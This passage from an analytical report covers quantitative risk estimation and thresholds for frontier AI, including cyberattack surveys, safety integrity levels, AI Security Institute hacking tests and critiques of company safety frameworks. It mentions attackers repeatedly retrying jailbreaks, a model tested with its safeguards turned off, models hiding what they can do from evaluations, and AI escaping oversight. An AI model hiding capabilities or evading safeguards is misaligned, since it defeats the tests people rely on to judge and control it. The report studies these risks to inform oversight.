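Halstead and Righetti also estimated the risk by multiplying separate estimates of attackers' ability, their willingness to attack and the damage. This method put the extra damage from the first major worm at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The direct survey implied an increase of $23 billion to $52 billion from all worms. The survey figure covers more worms, but Halstead and Righetti expect the largest attacks to cause most of the damage, so much of the gap probably comes from the choice of method.

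A reader commenting on SaferAI's summary argued that asking experts directly about total damage would give better answers than multiplying many narrow estimates. More profitable attacks would attract far more attackers, and larger losses would lead companies to spend more on defence. SaferAI's models leave out both effects because they treat the factors as independent and hold defences constant. The reader added that if experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they must disagree with how the organisers combined the answers.

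SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that some older studies had found that splitting a question improves estimates. A company also can't tell from an overall figure which step to protect. But SaferAI accepted that errors in combining the answers might cancel out the benefit.

In the worm study, the split question gave the more believable dollar figure, but Halstead and Righetti could judge that only because a historical record existed. For a harm with no record, a developer would do better to use both methods and investigate any large gap between their estimates before relying on either.

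### Setting the limit

A risk estimate is of little use for a deployment decision until someone sets a limit. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish risk thresholds, which are limits on risk, from capability thresholds, which are levels of ability beyond which a model would pose too much risk. They want companies to set a risk threshold, use it to work out capability thresholds and then base most decisions on the capability thresholds. Suppose the company in the example improves its safeguards so that only 0.1% of attempts get past them. It can then meet its limit of 0.01 attacks a year as long as no more than 1% of the people who get help succeed. It could set its capability threshold at the point where experts expect a model to raise that share above 1%.

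This compromise makes sense for now because risk estimates are still too uncertain to decide most cases by themselves. Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds should guide decisions more directly if the estimates become more reliable, and that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees similar difficulties. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, it says risk thresholds are harder to set for AI than for established industries because historical data is lacking, failures may be unprecedented, and people and technology interact in complex ways. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD article with the same main title as Koessler and colleagues' paper, warns against relying on the analogy with nuclear power and aviation.

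A limit on the total risk may be unworkable if the risk is already high. In the worm survey, the chance of a $10 billion attack was 5% to 12% even without further AI progress, so no developer could bring it below 1% by restricting its own model. A developer can more reasonably answer for the risk its model adds, but then someone has to decide how much added risk is too much. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* asks whether a 10% increase in cybercrime should trigger action, or only a larger one. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so even a 10% increase would add tens of billions.

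Someone also has to divide the limit among developers. If ten companies each meet a limit of 0.01 attacks a year, the public could face one attack every ten years.

### Levels of protection

Industrial safety engineers turn risk targets into standard grades called safety integrity levels. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four. At level 1, a protection system that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shut-off valve, may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows at most one failure in 10,000.

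To choose a level, an engineer works backwards from the target. The company in the example faces 1,000 attempts a year, and 1% of them would cause harm without safeguards, which makes ten harmful attacks a year. To reduce that to 0.01, the safeguards must stop all but one attempt in 1,000, which corresponds to level 3. The standard also prescribes development methods for software at each level, because engineers cannot calculate software's failure rate as they would a valve's.

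A similar scale for AI safeguards would give developers and regulators a common language, but a percentage alone would not be enough. Unlike the pressures on a plant's valve, attackers look for the requests that a safeguard handles worst. Each level would therefore have to state whom the safeguard can stop and for how long. RAND researchers have already built a scale of this kind for protecting models from theft. Halstead and Righetti describe its second level as enough to stop most moderate efforts by individual hackers.

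### Attackers who keep trying

If an attempt means a single request, a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards is poor protection. Someone who makes 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and after 300 tries the chance is 95%. The company should therefore count a whole campaign by one attacker as one attempt, and it should give red-teamers as much time as a real attacker would have.

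The number of attempts also depends on the safeguards. If someone publishes a reliable jailbreak, the share of attempts that succeed may rise tenfold, and the news may triple the number of attempts. The risk would then be 30 times as high, but an analyst who changed only the success rate would estimate ten times. Strong safeguards can reduce the number of attempts by persuading attackers to use another model. That lowers the developer's own risk figure, but reduces the risk to the public by less if the other model is just as capable.

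Defenders adapt too. In the worm survey, the median respondent in each group expected the risk to fall if software companies got a suitable model four months before everyone else. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough to fix the vulnerabilities the model found, and estimates of the benefit varied widely.

### Harms with no record

Experts have much less data on rarer harms than on cybercrime, which leaves a record even though victims hide many attacks. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems and gained several other abilities.

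Nobody can check such a figure by waiting, because an annual risk of 0.3% means about one event every 330 years. But researchers can test predictions about the steps that could lead to one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared forecasts with the results of a randomised trial of whether language models improve people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. This is a reason not to rely on specialists alone, though one trial cannot establish who would be better at predicting an epidemic.

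After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak. They also said that if a future trial found AI made people five times as successful in the laboratory, they would expect outbreaks to become only twice as likely. That forecast depends on an untested judgement about the steps between laboratory success and an outbreak, and this judgement matters as much as the trial.

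Researchers may not even agree on the steps that lead to loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight. SaferAI wrote in the comments on its summary that it was taking a very different and more qualitative approach to that risk.

### Why AI evidence expires

An estimate of AI risk can become outdated within months, whereas engineers can use a pump's failure record for years because the pump changes little. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability on simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, reports that these two OpenAI models compromised its hardest network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last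 "for a lot longer".

A safety case based on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have been sound for that model but could not have been relied on for its successors. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, that no security team was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore evidence about what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. It does not show how many attackers would get past them, or that anyone can use the public version to break into a company. The low price of an attack may also increase the number of attempts, since the quickest run used only about $50 of computing, which more people can afford.

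Even forecasts of progress have gone out of date quickly. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time human experts need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of how long this length takes to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that newer models then exceeded the later projection too. If risk rose in proportion to this measure, which nobody has shown, a developer with a tenfold safety margin would use it up in 27 months at the slower rate and 16 months at the faster one.

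The forecasts in the worm study have held up just as badly. The median expert had predicted that in 2031 AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build elite exploits, and the median superforecaster had predicted 2029. In April 2026, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which was far better at building exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti now call both forecasts conservative.

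A developer should give its estimate an expiry date and list the events that would invalidate the estimate sooner, such as a new model, a new tool for the existing model or a published jailbreak. It also needs a faster way to update the estimate, because if one scenario takes experts eight weeks, a full set could be out of date before they finish.

### What companies and regulators require

Neither the EU nor California sets a numerical limit on acceptable AI risk in its main rules for the most advanced models. Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Measure 4.1 of the Code, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires companies to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Companies must base the tiers on capabilities and may add estimates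 of risk. A company can therefore follow this measure without estimating how often its model will cause harm.

California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A vague commitment is harder to violate, so the law may discourage companies from committing to a numerical risk target.

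Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria in December 2025. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. OpenAI's framework, for instance, bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in its framework as more flexible while understanding of the risks is still developing.

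These scores come from SaferAI, which promotes quantitative risk management and helped design the approach behind the criteria, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with that approach. The scores also cover only what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less in practice. But readers can easily verify that the documents lack clear risk limits, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* later found the same gap.

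Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened in newer frameworks without a clear explanation, and Anthropic has since dropped its unilateral promises to slow down or stop. Without such a promise, a company that set a numerical limit could exceed it and carry on.

Several companies also judge their risk relative to their competitors'. If each accepts a little more risk because the others already have, total risk can keep rising without any company breaking its own rule.

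### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer see the missing numbers as a sign of a deeper problem. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Their paper, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, examines the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five companies list the dangers they can foresee, test for them and add protections when a test gives a warning. The paper argues that this works only if the list is nearly complete and the tests rarely miss a dangerous ability, and that the companies have not justified either assumption.

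A test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, since someone may later find a way to get more out of it, and a model may hide what it can do. Collman and colleagues say that companies often treat the result as an upper bound. They also criticise Anthropic for leaving highly persuasive AI out of its commitments on the grounds that the risk was not yet well enough understood. In their view, a company may set a risk aside if it can show the risk is below a stated level, but poor understanding is a reason for more caution.

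They ask each company to publish the following, with an explanation of how it arrived at the numbers:

- its estimate of the total risk, including risks that nobody has identified;
- how reliable it expects its protections to be;
- how often its tests miss a danger or raise a false alarm;
- how much remaining risk it is willing to accept.

Some details of the critique are out of date. For example, it covers OpenAI's 2023 framework, which the company has since replaced. Its main complaint still applies, because Stelling and colleagues found the same lack of stated limits in the later frameworks. Collman and colleagues also believe honest estimates would show that companies should stop building more capable models, but readers can accept their case for publishing estimates without sharing that belief.

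Collman and colleagues argue that a company already guesses at unidentified risks when it decides to release a model, and that an explicit estimate lets others see the guess and dispute it. They are answering the objection that a number for these risks would be a guess, and that publishing it would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. SaferAI makes the same argument for explicit estimates, citing the history of nuclear power, where critics could challenge the first risk assessments because the analysts had written down their assumptions.

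People who describe a risk in the same words may disagree about its size, and using numbers makes the disagreement visible. Anthropic and METR both called the risk from misaligned models low, but one person may use "low" to mean one in 100 and another to mean one in 100,000. In the cyberattack example, a critic who believes 10% of attempts get past the safeguards can see that the company assumed 1% and ask for the tests behind that figure.

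This benefit is limited because an explicit estimate shows only the assumptions included in it. The reader who questioned SaferAI's method warned that a tidy calculation may leave out the considerations that matter most, such as a government stepping in once losses become large. A company that wants to pass can also choose favourable inputs. If it assumed 300 attempts a year instead of 1,000, and 0.3% instead of 1% for each of the other two factors, its estimate would fall from 0.1 attacks a year to about 0.003, well below the limit. None of those changes would look unreasonable by itself, so outsiders need to see the evidence for each input as well as the final number.
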